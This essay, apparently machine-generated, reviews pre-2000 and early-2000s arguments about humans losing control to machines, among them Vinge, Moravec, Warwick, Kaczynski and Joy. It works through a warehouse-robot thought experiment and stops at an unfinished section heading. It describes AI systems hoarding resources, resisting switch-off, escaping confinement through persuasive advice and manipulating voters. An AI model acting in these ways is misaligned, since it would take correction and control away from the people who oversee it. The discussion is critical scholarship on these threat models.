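# Machines with goals of their own: the early-2000s argument about losing control, and what later work found

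## The argument and the terms it needs

Around 2000, some futurists (writers who forecast how technology will develop over the long term) and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to extend human abilities) argued that humans could end up with no part in the decisions that shape their lives. They were thinking of machines that could gather their own information and pursue their own needs. They argued that people will hand decisions to machines, and that machines will come to have goals that nobody gave them. They feared loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the systems that decide what happens.

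No single text contains the whole argument. Its parts lie scattered across essays, books and robotics papers. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. (Information) Machines gather their own information about the world and no longer depend on people to supply it.
2. (Own goals) Machines act on needs or goals that no designer or user assigned to them.
3. (Handover) People stop directing the machines and leave decisions to them.
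4. (No return) People then cannot correct what the machines do, or take the decisions back.

If all this happens, people have lost control. But few versions of the argument need every premise, and it matters a lot which ones a writer relies on.

Suppose a company buys a robot to move parcels around a warehouse. The robot reads its own sensors and plans its own routes. After some years it also decides what the warehouse stocks. The staff who used to decide this have left, and nobody who remains understands the stock plan well enough to change it. The company has lost control of its warehouse, even though the robot's only goal is the one the company gave it. This loss of control depends on Information, Handover and No return, but not on Own goals. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought this version of the argument to a wide readership in 2000.

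In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler uses the same distinction to separate two worries. The first is that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, could generate its own goals that diverge from humanity's. The second is about self-driving cars, weapons and similar systems, which are autonomous only in the sense that people cede control to them within some domain. Wheeler thinks the second worry is arguably more pressing, since such systems already exist or soon will.

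One way of measuring Handover leaves goals out. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, describe a proposal by Barber and Martin (1999) to equate an agent's autonomy with its share in making a decision. An agent that decides alone, for itself and for everyone else, has complete autonomy, while one with no share only takes commands. In the warehouse, the staff move from the top of this scale to the bottom while the robot's goal stays the same.

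If the robot does act on a goal that nobody assigned, the argument no longer needs handover, because a capable enough machine might get its way against people who never stopped giving orders. But a warehouse robot that tidies the shelves unasked threatens nobody, so the argument must also assume that the machine's goals conflict with what people want and that the machine can prevail.

Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, comes close to denying that the argument needs a premise about conflict. He argues that as robots gain autonomy, their goals will become completely independent of human ones, and instruction will stop working because it can only trigger a change in such a system, while the system's own structure determines what that change is. Yet his own example of horses is a counterexample, since they have goals of their own and people have ridden them for thousands of years. He replies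 that people managed to domesticate only 14 of 148 mammals, and that robots, which share no ancestry with humans, may meet none of the conditions that made those 14 cases possible. This is a fair reason for worry, but it concedes that independent goals and human direction can coexist, so an argument from Own goals to loss of control needs a premise about which goals the machines will have.

The two claims in the argument support each other mainly at No return. Without Own goals, the reason people cannot take decisions back has to lie in the people and their institutions, for instance in skills they have lost. With Own goals, the reason can be that the machine is pursuing something that correction would frustrate. These are different mechanisms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Proof that machines will never have goals of their own would therefore not change the case of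 the stock plan.

### What "own goal" can mean

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Programmers were using this distinction long before the debate about control. Witten's *In Search of "Autonomy"* reviews a classification of human goals that Schank and Abelson published in 1977 for programs meant to understand stories. Their example of an instrumental goal is finding a babysitter. The classification also has a class of goals that call for general planning, such as knowing something, getting near something and gaining control of something. Goals like these help with many other goals, an idea that later writers developed as instrumental convergence.

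Suppose the warehouse manager arrives one morning to find the robot parked across three chargers, keeping the other robots away from them. At least four explanations are possible, and under each one, "the robot has a goal of its own" means something different.

The most mundane explanation is that hoarding chargers helps the robot move parcels. The robot loses time in queues, and a planner told to maximise parcels per day has found a way to shorten the queue. Nobody assigned the goal of holding chargers, but it is an instrumental goal, derived from one that somebody did assign. If the parcels were cancelled, the robot would have no reason to hoard chargers.

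Perhaps the robot learned the wrong thing instead. Its engineers trained it by trial and error in a hall where the parcels always stood beside the chargers, so a robot that headed for chargers would have scored as well as one that headed for parcels. In the new warehouse the parcels stand elsewhere, and the robot drives competently to the chargers. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Holding chargers may be a final goal that the engineers put in without knowing it.

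A robot can also generate goals from motivations that its designers built in. For example, designers might give a robot standing preferences for full batteries and unfamiliar objects, and leave it to work out how to act on them. On a quiet night, it may set itself the task of inspecting the new chargers, and then of keeping one in reserve. The designers chose the preferences but not these tasks, which they may not have foreseen.

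Finally, the robot may hoard chargers to keep itself running, whatever its orders are. This sense is closest to the "needs" of the original argument. A need becomes a goal only when the system acts to meet it. An electric drill, for example, needs electricity but does nothing to get it. But if the robot recharges only because flat batteries would delay the parcels, self-maintenance is another instrumental goal, which should lapse when the orders do.

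Taking away the orders is therefore a good way to tell some of these cases apart. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, proposes a way to do this for AI systems, called the Idle-Gap Test. The tester removes every user prompt, scheduled trigger and outside event, then looks for activity that comes from the system's internal state. The test does not measure how much a system can do once someone has told it to act on its own. Presgraves scored six systems, five of them from public documentation and product behaviour, and found that only one stayed active when nothing prompted it. He was the sole rater and had built that system, so the scores deserve little weight. The test is still a reasonable way to look for goals that a system generates from built-in motivations. It would miss derived and mislearned goals, such as hoarding chargers, which can show up only while the system is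 at work.

### Adopting goals and generating them

Robot builders and software researchers had already faced this ambiguity in the 1990s, because they called so much of what they built "autonomous". In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, Smithers (1997) complained that such loose usage had left the field without an important concept.

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an object as anything with a set of attributes and a set of actions, and a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment. An agent is an object together with at least one goal, which may belong to someone else. A coffee cup is therefore an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, and just an object when it serves no one. Luck and d'Inverno do not suppose that the cup has a goal of its own, only that it satisfies the drinker's.

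If every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Somewhere there must be agents that generate goals, and Luck and d'Inverno reserve the word "autonomous" for these. What such agents have in addition is motivations: desires or preferences that can lead to goals without themselves describing any state of the world. Greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal that greed may generate. Formally, an autonomous agent is an agent whose set of motivations, M, is not empty. M then fixes the function by which the agent chooses what to do:

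actions = f_M(goals, perceptions, environment)

If M changes, the same goals in the same surroundings can lead to different behaviour.

Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a factory robot with three motivations. "Achievement" means fixing tyres onto cars, "hunger" means keeping up its power level, and "self-preservation" means avoiding breakdowns. Normally the robot generates goals about tyres. When its power runs low, it may stop working on tyres and generate the goal of recharging, and when it is close to overheating, it can generate the goal of pausing. They count this robot as autonomous because its goals arise in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

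Somebody did impose the motivations, though, and Luck and d'Inverno say they have not explained how motivations produce goals. Their framework shows where a machine's own goals would come in, but gives no reason to expect those goals to surprise anyone. A machine that recharges when its battery runs low, for example, is doing what its manufacturer would have wanted.

Witten considers the objection that a program's goals are "just programmed in" and replies that much the same is true of animals. He draws on the anatomist J. Z. Young, who described brain cells whose sensitivity to salt sets how much water the body holds. Witten concludes that it is not clear how programs with embedded goals differ in principle from goal-seeking systems in nature. If he is right, a goal can be the machine's own even if it was built in. For the argument about control, it matters more whether designers can foresee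 which goals the built-in motivations will produce.

In their later chapter, Luck and colleagues add that generating goals is different from being independent. An agent can rely on others for help with everything it does and still generate its own goals. It can also adopt other agents' goals to further its own ends. Obedience is therefore weak evidence of what kind of agent a machine is. A warehouse robot that follows every order might be only an instrument, or it might have motivations that following orders happens to serve.

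The roboticist Luc Steels distinguished automatic from autonomous systems in wording he borrowed from Smithers, which Riegler quotes in turn. Automatic systems "steer themselves along a given path" and correct for disturbances. Autonomous systems also develop the laws and strategies by which they regulate themselves. A warehouse robot that finds its way around a spilled pallet is automatic, however clever the detour, but it would be autonomous if it could revise the rules it steers by. Smithers held that no robot built up to 1997 was autonomous in this sense, and that robots would have to become so to cope with places as unpredictable as those where people live. If he was right, engineers have a practical reason to build machines that satisfy Own goals, and there is no need to assume that such machines would appear by accident.

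Steels also gave self-maintenance a central place. *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (Steels, 1995) describes small robots made of electronics and Lego, with about a dozen sensors each, that recharge themselves by sliding into a charging station. *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (Steels, 1995) relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. By that standard, recharging matters more for the robot than handling the parcels.

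The animal behaviour researcher David McFarland worked with two related ideas, self-sufficiency and motivational autonomy. Self-sufficiency concerns how a robot gets its supplies, and motivational autonomy, a notion that Luck and colleagues credit to Castelfranchi, concerns where its goals come from. *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (Kelly, Holland and colleagues, 1999), which McFarland co-wrote, points out that nearly all mobile robots at some time need humans to provide energy or information, whereas the simplest animals do not. The researchers set out to build a robot predator that would need neither from humans. A robot can have one kind of independence without the other. It might find all its own power and still do exactly what its owner says, or generate its own goals while plugged into the wall. *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* describes energy and motivation as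 topics that researchers had studied separately, and combines them in a simulated robot with an artificial metabolism.

*Guilty Robots* (2009), a blog post on McFarland's book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, sets out some of the categories he used to clarify what it takes to have a goal. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour once it reaches the goal, like a robot that stops charging when its battery is full. A goal-seeking system works towards a goal that nothing inside it represents. A robot wired to turn towards warm floor would reach its chargers this way if the floor around them were warm. McFarland put goal-directed systems in a separate class, though most writers use "goal-directed" more broadly, for any system that adapts its actions to changing circumstances so as to reach the same outcome.

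Some of this talk is loose. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how artificial life researchers used the word "autonomy" and concluded that "goal", "purpose" and "agenda" were generally metaphors, which one writer had applied even to a thermostat. They also describe a stricter tradition, from theoretical biology, in which a system is autonomous only if its own activity produces and maintains it. No robot of the time qualified. A warehouse robot stays intact when its battery runs flat, whereas an animal has to keep eating to maintain its body.

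Wheeler sets a different high bar for autonomy. He starts from Margaret Boden's view that autonomy comes in degrees. On that view, a system is more autonomous the more its own history has shaped its behaviour, the more its inner mechanisms organise themselves, and the more it can reflect on and change those mechanisms. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and revise it as evidence comes in, which raises hard questions about selfhood and perhaps consciousness. His guiding intuition is that the superintelligence scenario becomes a threat only once a machine is fully autonomous. That seems too demanding. The robot that learned to seek chargers in the wrong hall is blocking them even though it has no life-plan. Whether anyone can move it depends on what it can do and whether the company still employs someone who knows how to switch it off.

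## Machines with purposes of their own: writing before 2000

The idea that machines might come to rule people is older than the computer. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, sent a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He suggested that machines evolve much as animals do, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He thought machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world", yet have the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants".

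The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but Butler also makes a recognisable argument. He says that more people every day spend their lives tending machines, and that the machines will probably treat them kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines cannot feed, repair or reproduce themselves without human help. He calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, they are already enslaved. The letter describes Handover and No return without Own goals. Its machines are supreme only in that people have arranged their lives around the machines' upkeep and cannot stop.

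Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, took Butler's prediction seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His evidence was a type of checkers program that learned from experience. It periodically reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces, to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. But the program had changed only how it judged positions, and its goal was still the one the programmer had set, to win at checkers.

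Most of Wiener's worries are that machines act too fast and follow instructions too literally. People may understand what a machine is doing only after it has done it. In one of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum productivity fills up with unsaleable bottles and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points but sacrifice national survival, because the rules of the game left out what the country actually wanted. In all these cases people supply the final goal and get it wrong, so Wiener advised them to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

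In one passage, Wiener went further. He compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, and he held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But he did not explain where a machine would get wishes of its own, which a Greek slave had before anyone bought him.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is a large proviso, because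 Good's definition covers the machine's abilities but not its goals, so we can't tell from his argument whether it would be docile.

### Vinge: why superhuman machines would not stay tools

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity because, from then on, people would no longer be able to understand the progress machines were driving. He thought a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits or chimpanzees.

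The comparison with humans and rabbits does not show much. Humans are cleverer than rabbits, but rabbits also did not design them or give them their purposes. The comparison supports Vinge only if intelligence alone makes a creature independent, which is the point at issue. His own essay gives a reason to doubt this. He expects that after the singularity, machines of roughly human ability will do minor jobs, and that some will be very human-like but have a "dedication" that would put a person in a mental hospital. If a machine can be as intelligent as a human and remain wholly dedicated to its job, human-level intelligence is not enough to make it independent. Greater intelligence might be, but Vinge gives no argument for this.

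Vinge does argue carefully that people could not contain such a machine. He is answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and use their results safely. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take the masters about half a minute. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He thinks that a mind better than human, and not just faster, would differ from us even more profoundly.

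This is quite a strong argument about the machine's ability to escape. People confine the machine in order to use its advice, and they cannot use the advice without letting it affect what they do. But the prisoner in the story is a human being, who naturally wants to get out. If we put a very fast chess program in the house instead, we would have no reason to expect an escape, however long it ran. Vinge's argument depends on the machine wanting its freedom, and he supplies that desire by asking the reader to imagine being the machine.

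Later in the essay, Vinge (1993) considers whether it would be safer to reach superhuman intelligence by enhancing people. He worries that millions of years of evolution have left humans inclined to see competition as deadly. He says a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This is the closest he comes to a theory of where goals come from, and it counts against his story about the house. If people owe their fiercer motives to evolution, a machine that did not evolve may lack whatever makes a human prisoner plan an escape.

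Vinge has a different objection to built-in rules, the best known of which are the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, forbidding robots to harm people. Vinge thinks that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than versions without them, and that competition would lead people to favour the abler, more dangerous versions. He uses the same reasoning against legal bans, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

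The pressure in this argument comes entirely from rivalry between people, so the argument does not depend on machines having goals. It does depend on the claim that safety rules make machines less capable, and whether that is true depends on the rule. A warehouse robot with a speed limit moves fewer parcels. But a rule that makes the robot obey its owner is part of what the owner is paying for, and a competitor who left it out would have a worse product. Vinge needs the rules that matter for safety to reduce ability, as the speed limit does, and he asserts that all of them do. He may be right about some of them, particularly in war, where a weapon that waits for permission could lose to one that does not.

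### Moravec: competition between companies without people

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a process that could give machines new goals. He published books on the future of robots in 1988 and 1999, and his essay *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) lays out the process step by step. The essay begins with four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade and having more computing power than the last.

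Robots of the first generation (2000 to 2010) would have the brain power of a reptile and, in Moravec's phrase, the personality of a washing machine. The second generation (2010 to 2020) would learn on the job, through conditioning programs that make successful actions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. This learning would begin to weaken the owner's control. Moravec expects that the conditioning system might eventually suppress an entire application program if it gave consistently bad results. A kitchen robot that kept ruining soufflés might stop making them, whatever recipe its owner had installed. He also expects interactions between conditioning programs to be too entangled to predict, so manufacturers would have to test them in simulation first.

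Moravec's third generation of robots (2020 to 2030) would carry a simulation of the world and rehearse actions before taking them. The fourth (2030 to 2040) would add reasoning at a human level. Owners could then give robots very general orders, such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and leave them to work out the details, but people would still state the purpose. Moravec does not expect clever robots to resent their position, although Wiener's comparison with slaves might suggest they would. He says that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because humans inherit needs that conflict with the role, whereas engineers can build a robot to enjoy it.

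New goals enter the story with companies. Moravec's argument is spread over several pages of forecasts, but it goes roughly like this:

1. (Automation) Robots replace human workers until some companies contain no people. Humans remain as customers, and as voters who tax the companies and live on the proceeds.
2. (Built-in law) The voters make every company carry a body of law in its software, as something that it is disposed to obey.
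3. (Space) To pay their taxes, companies must keep inventing things that people will buy. Large and dangerous research is cheaper away from Earth, so companies set up research divisions in the solar system.
4. (Orphans) Some parent companies fail. Their divisions in space no longer have customers, taxes or voters. They redesign themselves, and the built-in law gradually matters less.
5. (Rivalry) The orphans compete for space, materials and energy with one another and with former humans who have converted themselves into machines. Those that fall behind are likely to be eaten.
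6. (Selection) Each of these beings has a "constitution", a core of principles that it rarely changes. Now and then one constitution alters slightly, or one being adopts part of another's. Constitutions that work well spread, and bad ones die out with their owners.

At the end of this process, the machines' principles are the result of selection pressure, meaning whatever makes some variants survive, spread or be kept more than others. This can happen without any machine waking up or any designer making a mistake. A constitution that neglected survival would tend to disappear, so we would expect the remaining ones to favour it. Unlike Vinge, Moravec argues for Own goals, and the goals he arrives at are close to the "needs" of the original argument.

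On Earth, according to Moravec, only companies that can devise services of interest to their customers will earn enough to survive. As in Butler, people do the selecting, and they select for usefulness to themselves, so competition produces machines that are good at pleasing people. It begins to produce something else at Orphans, where people drop out of the selecting. The argument for independent goals therefore rests mostly on that step, not on competition by itself.

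Orphans is also the step with the least support. Moravec has just described companies so law-abiding that they would be "happy to die to ensure their legality", so he needs to explain why such a company would let its legal principles fade while it redesigned itself. He answers that the situations covered by the law will rarely arise in space and that no voters will be there to direct the changes. That might be enough over a very long time. But he also expects former companies to keep much of corporate law, because changing time-tested principles is risky and a reputation for decency is valuable among beings who live forever and remember everybody. And he expects these beings to propagate less by reproducing than by rebuilding themselves, which would make selection weaker than it is among animals. His argument is that machine goals would drift away from the ones people assigned, but it is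 unclear how far they would drift and whether the result would be bad for humans. Moravec was worried enough to suggest that lawful companies might have to defend the planet.

In Moravec's story, people could lose control much earlier than this, even if every company kept pursuing the goals it was given. He expects companies competing for customers to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers", and he stresses that they will just be doing their job. The customers are also the voters who are supposed to control the companies. If companies can steer what people buy, they can presumably steer how people vote, which would remove the scheme's main safeguard.

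### Warwick: the will to survive and the off switch

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the most alarming predictions of the three and reached the largest audience in Britain. In *March of the Machines*, published in March 1997, he argued that economic incentives and arms races would push people to give machines more and more autonomy, and that machines that modified themselves toward a will to survive would probably resist being switched off.

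These are separate arguments, and the one about rivalry does not need the one about survival. Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, a newspaper article published the day after the book, imagines a defence network that answers an attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighters without any human action. An intelligent version might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had a network of its own. Nobody could safely switch it off, because that would leave the country exposed. Warwick says something similar about the internet, which he thinks is too big to switch off and which people depend on too much. (Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written about dependence on machines in a 1995 manifesto that Bill Joy would later quote.)

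In Warwick's military case, people leave the network running because they fear the enemy. The network fires first as an instrumental goal, because someone told it to win. This is a plausible route to losing control, and it doesn't require the network to have a will to survive. But Warwick also predicts that machines will enslave humans, keeping them on farms and perhaps as pets. A network whose only goal is to defend its country would have no reason to do this, so that part of his prediction requires machines with goals of their own.

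Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of a revised edition of Warwick's book, reports that for Warwick the threat will come from machines that "are given, or evolve, a goal of self-preservation". Andrew's example of machines likely to be given this goal is autonomous weapons, particularly cruise missiles. The example is odd, because a cruise missile protects itself only until it can destroy itself at its target. On Andrew's account, the greatest threat may come from computer networks that trade on the stock market, because they pursue goals, work too fast for humans to check, and have goals that "could easily come to include" self-preservation. Andrew's summary gives no argument that this would happen easily.

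The idea that machines might evolve the goal is more plausible. Suppose machines change their own programs or copy themselves with small variations, as Warwick told The Independent they would one day be able to do. If some versions happen to be harder to switch off, they will tend to stay on, and eventually most of the machines still running will be of that kind. Moravec also appealed to selection, and writers in the 2020s have taken the argument much further. But people select machines too, and they are likely to scrap a robot that resists being switched off while it is still weak enough to unplug. To spread, a will to survive would have to go unnoticed or appear only in machines that people were already unable or unwilling to do without.

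Warwick's own evidence came from the Seven Dwarfs, a group of small wheeled robots in his laboratory. They learned to move around without hitting things and looked for a charger when they needed one, and some improved over successive generations in a rough imitation of evolution. In 1998 one of them, having learned to get around a pen in Reading, trained another robot in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. Warwick saw this as a simple demonstration that robots learn and adapt, and said in Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) that "they aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". He is right that nobody had programmed the robot's movements in detail, but presumably somebody at Reading had decided that avoiding walls would count as success, much as Wiener's programmer had decided to count wins. The robots worked out for themselves how to meet that goal, which is far from setting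 a new one.

An undated essay from the early years of the public internet, Prospect's *Lock up your laptops*, at least addresses a question that Warwick passes over, whether it is anthropomorphic to assume that computers would want to take over. Its author answers with a computer system given a single instruction, to repair itself. The system fixes existing faults and scans for potential ones, and its scans include the people around it who are able to intervene. It will therefore act as though it were defending itself against them, with behaviour "similar to paranoia".

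This derivation requires only an assigned goal and a system that looks ahead, not evolution or an awakening. The conclusion depends on how the engineers define a fault. If a fault is anything that could stop the machine running, then a technician about to unplug it is a fault. If a fault is any departure from what the technicians want, then the technicians decide what needs repairing. The essay does not show that engineers would choose the dangerous definition, though they might easily do so without thinking.

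The same author answers readers who said people could simply switch the computers off. Somebody has to design and install a switch before anyone can use it, and the internet has none. Its users would also resist giving any authority the power to cut them off. This seems right, but the essay's main example of computers running out of control is the Wall Street crash of 1987, which by the essay's own account ended when people shut the markets.

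Reviewing Warwick's *March of the Machines* in the New Statesman in April 1997, John Durant objected that Warwick treated machines as people. Warwick had written that the chess computer Deep Blue "let" Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game who was the better player. Durant could not tell how seriously to take this. The personification matters to Warwick's argument because a reader who already thinks of Deep Blue as having pride will not ask where a machine's will to survive would come from.

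Colton (2000) complained that Warwick was distorting the image of the field in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, an article written with the committee of Britain's biggest AI society. Colton compared Warwick to an astrologer, and put the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent, in the same category. Others doubted the timetable. *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen* (Humphrys, 1997) reminded a Cambridge audience that August that the first enthusiasts for computers had expected a race of intelligent machines within years. These are fair complaints about confidence, but they don't address the argument about goals, since slow progress would only postpone the question.

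Andrew's criticisms are more useful. He noticed that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it nearly true by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate us. He doubted that we could learn much about evolution in the real world from simulated evolution. He also thought that Warwick had compared the wrong things, because a breakaway group of machines would face humans working together with all the machines that had stayed loyal, so a takeover looks less likely. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made the same point in the journal Human Physiology in 2000. It is a good reply to the worry that some of the machines will rebel, provided that people can tell which machines are loyal.

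Andrew did not find this very comforting. People can persist in a disastrous course while nominally in control, he wrote, and intelligent machines could speed them along it. People might use machines in their wars, or play down harmful side effects for short-term benefits. They might also come to depend on machines that seem reliable and then run into an unforeseen bug. His example was the millennium bug, which people expected to bring down financial and other computer systems when the year 2000 arrived.

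## Handing decisions to machines: Bill Joy's essay and its critics, 2000 to 2006

Most computers kept working when the year 2000 arrived, but the fear of depending on them soon reached a much larger audience. In April, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology.

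Joy traced his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil was mostly hopeful in the book and expected people to merge with their machines, but he also quoted a bleak passage about machines that make all the decisions. Readers learned only when they turned the page that Theodore Kaczynski had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. The passage came from the manifesto that The New York Times and The Washington Post had published in the hope of ending the bombings. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning" and felt he had to confront it.

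### Kaczynski's two cases

The passage begins by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Either the machines then make all their own decisions, or some humans keep control of them. For the machine case, Kaczynski's argument is roughly this:

1. (Better results) Machines make better decisions than people do, so people let them make more and more decisions.
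2. (Complexity) Society becomes so complex that people are no longer able to make the decisions that keep it running.
3. (Ruinous switch-off) People depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

By then the machines are in effective control. Kaczynski thinks people could drift into having no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He says he is not claiming that people would hand over power voluntarily or that machines would seize it.

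None of these premises is about what the machines want, so the argument extends the case of the warehouse and its stock plan to a whole society. Better results explains why people would accept Handover, while Complexity and Ruinous switch-off are separate reasons for No return. Writers in the 2020s developed a similar idea under the name "gradual disempowerment".

Kaczynski's argument overlooks that people who can't do without machines may still be able to replace them. A city can't shut down its electricity grid without killing people, but it can change suppliers or close a power station. Similarly, people who can swap one decision-making system for another keep a good deal of control, even if they could never do the work themselves. Kaczynski misses this because he treats "the machines" as a single thing that is either on or off. For his argument to work, people would also have to be unable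 to judge the machines' results. That might well happen, because some results are hard to judge. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can tell that she woke up after surgery, but it is much harder to tell whether a different economic plan would have left a country richer.

Kaczynski also leaves unclear what would go wrong in the machine case. He says only that nobody can guess how such machines would behave and that humanity would be at their mercy. His argument supports loss of control but not disaster, because people would be better off if the machines' decisions kept bringing better results. A disaster would require something to change once people could no longer respond. The machines' instructions might go out of date, a fault might spread, or the machines might come to have goals of their own.

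In the elite case, ordinary people still control their own cars and personal computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski thinks this would differ from the present because better techniques would give the elite more power over everyone else, and nobody would need the masses for work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A more humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until they died out. Or it might look after them so thoroughly, with wholesome hobbies and psychological treatment for the dissatisfied, that they ended up with the status of domestic animals.

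The elite case fits badly with the other one. If society has become too complex for people to run, it is too complex for the elite as well, and they would have to accept the machines' decisions like everyone else. If the elite can still direct the machines, Complexity is false, at least for a small group with the best information. The elite case requires machines to do people's work, but not to make the important decisions.

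### What Joy adds and what he proposes

Joy found support for Kaczynski in Moravec's later book *Robot*, which predicted that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. On this account, machines would outbid people whether or not people still understood their own society. Moravec again relied on taxes to hold this off, perhaps for a long time.

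Joy's main addition is self-replication, which would let one robot become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He groups robots with engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) because he expects all of them to be able to reproduce. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and, for a time, closely guarded information. Joy thinks small groups or even individuals could use the new technologies to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He also expects computers in 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough to make an intelligent robot possible, and says that from there it is "only a small step to a robot species".

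Replication is a different danger from the one in Kaczynski's passage. Joy quotes Eric Drexler's description of artificial bacteria that spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. The bacteria would be out of control in the way a forest fire is, since they would make no decisions and nobody would depend on them.

Joy's remedy, which he calls relinquishment, is aimed mostly at replication and weapons. People would stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and would limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He considers shields against runaway replicators but fears they would be at least as dangerous as the replicators. He also considers moving into space, and asks who would be responsible for the people left behind. His model for relinquishment is the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological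 and chemical weapons built on that decision. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years. Biological weapons also had few buyers, whereas Joy admits that companies were developing the new technologies for profit.

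Relinquishment would be even less effective against Kaczynski's machine case. A program that schedules trains or approves loans does not copy itself, and knowing how it works is not dangerous. People come to depend on many useful products like these, and no single one is an obvious candidate for a ban. Joy was still working to make software more reliable, which he believed made the world safer. But if Kaczynski is right, people will come to depend on exactly this kind of software. Joy says he would be morally obliged to stop this work if he came to believe it did harm.

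Joy also reports an answer from Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Talking over dinner about people merging with robots, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That answer would not ease the fear of dependence, because Kaczynski predicted a gradual change that people would get used to.

### Kurzweil and More on giving technologies up

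Kurzweil accepted limited relinquishment, such as a rule proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, against building devices that could copy themselves in the natural environment. But he opposed giving up whole fields of research, because he thought only something like a totalitarian state could enforce such a ban and the work would otherwise go underground, to the people least likely to take care. He pointed to computer viruses as a case where defences had more or less kept pace with self-replicating threats.

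Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, thought broad relinquishment would fail. He also thought it would be wrong even if it worked, because people would die without the medicine that researchers had given up developing.

The argument about enforcement seriously weakens Joy's proposal, since he admits that inspection would have to be intrusive and that many people would resist it. The comparison with computer viruses is less convincing, because people can restore a computer from a backup. Joy had already pointed out that replication inside a computer network can at worst bring down the network, whereas replicating organisms or machines could do physical damage.

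Kurzweil and More's case against relinquishment supports Kaczynski's argument, because it is a good reason to expect Handover. If the benefits of new technology are too great, and the people eager to develop it too many, for any society to give it up, then a society will find it just as hard to give up machines that make better decisions than people do. Kurzweil's best answer to the machine case is his prediction that people will merge with their machines. If people's abilities grew along with the complexity of society, they might still understand it. But this only helps those who merge, and the rest would be in much the same position as the masses in Kaczynski's elite case.

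### Social institutions as brakes

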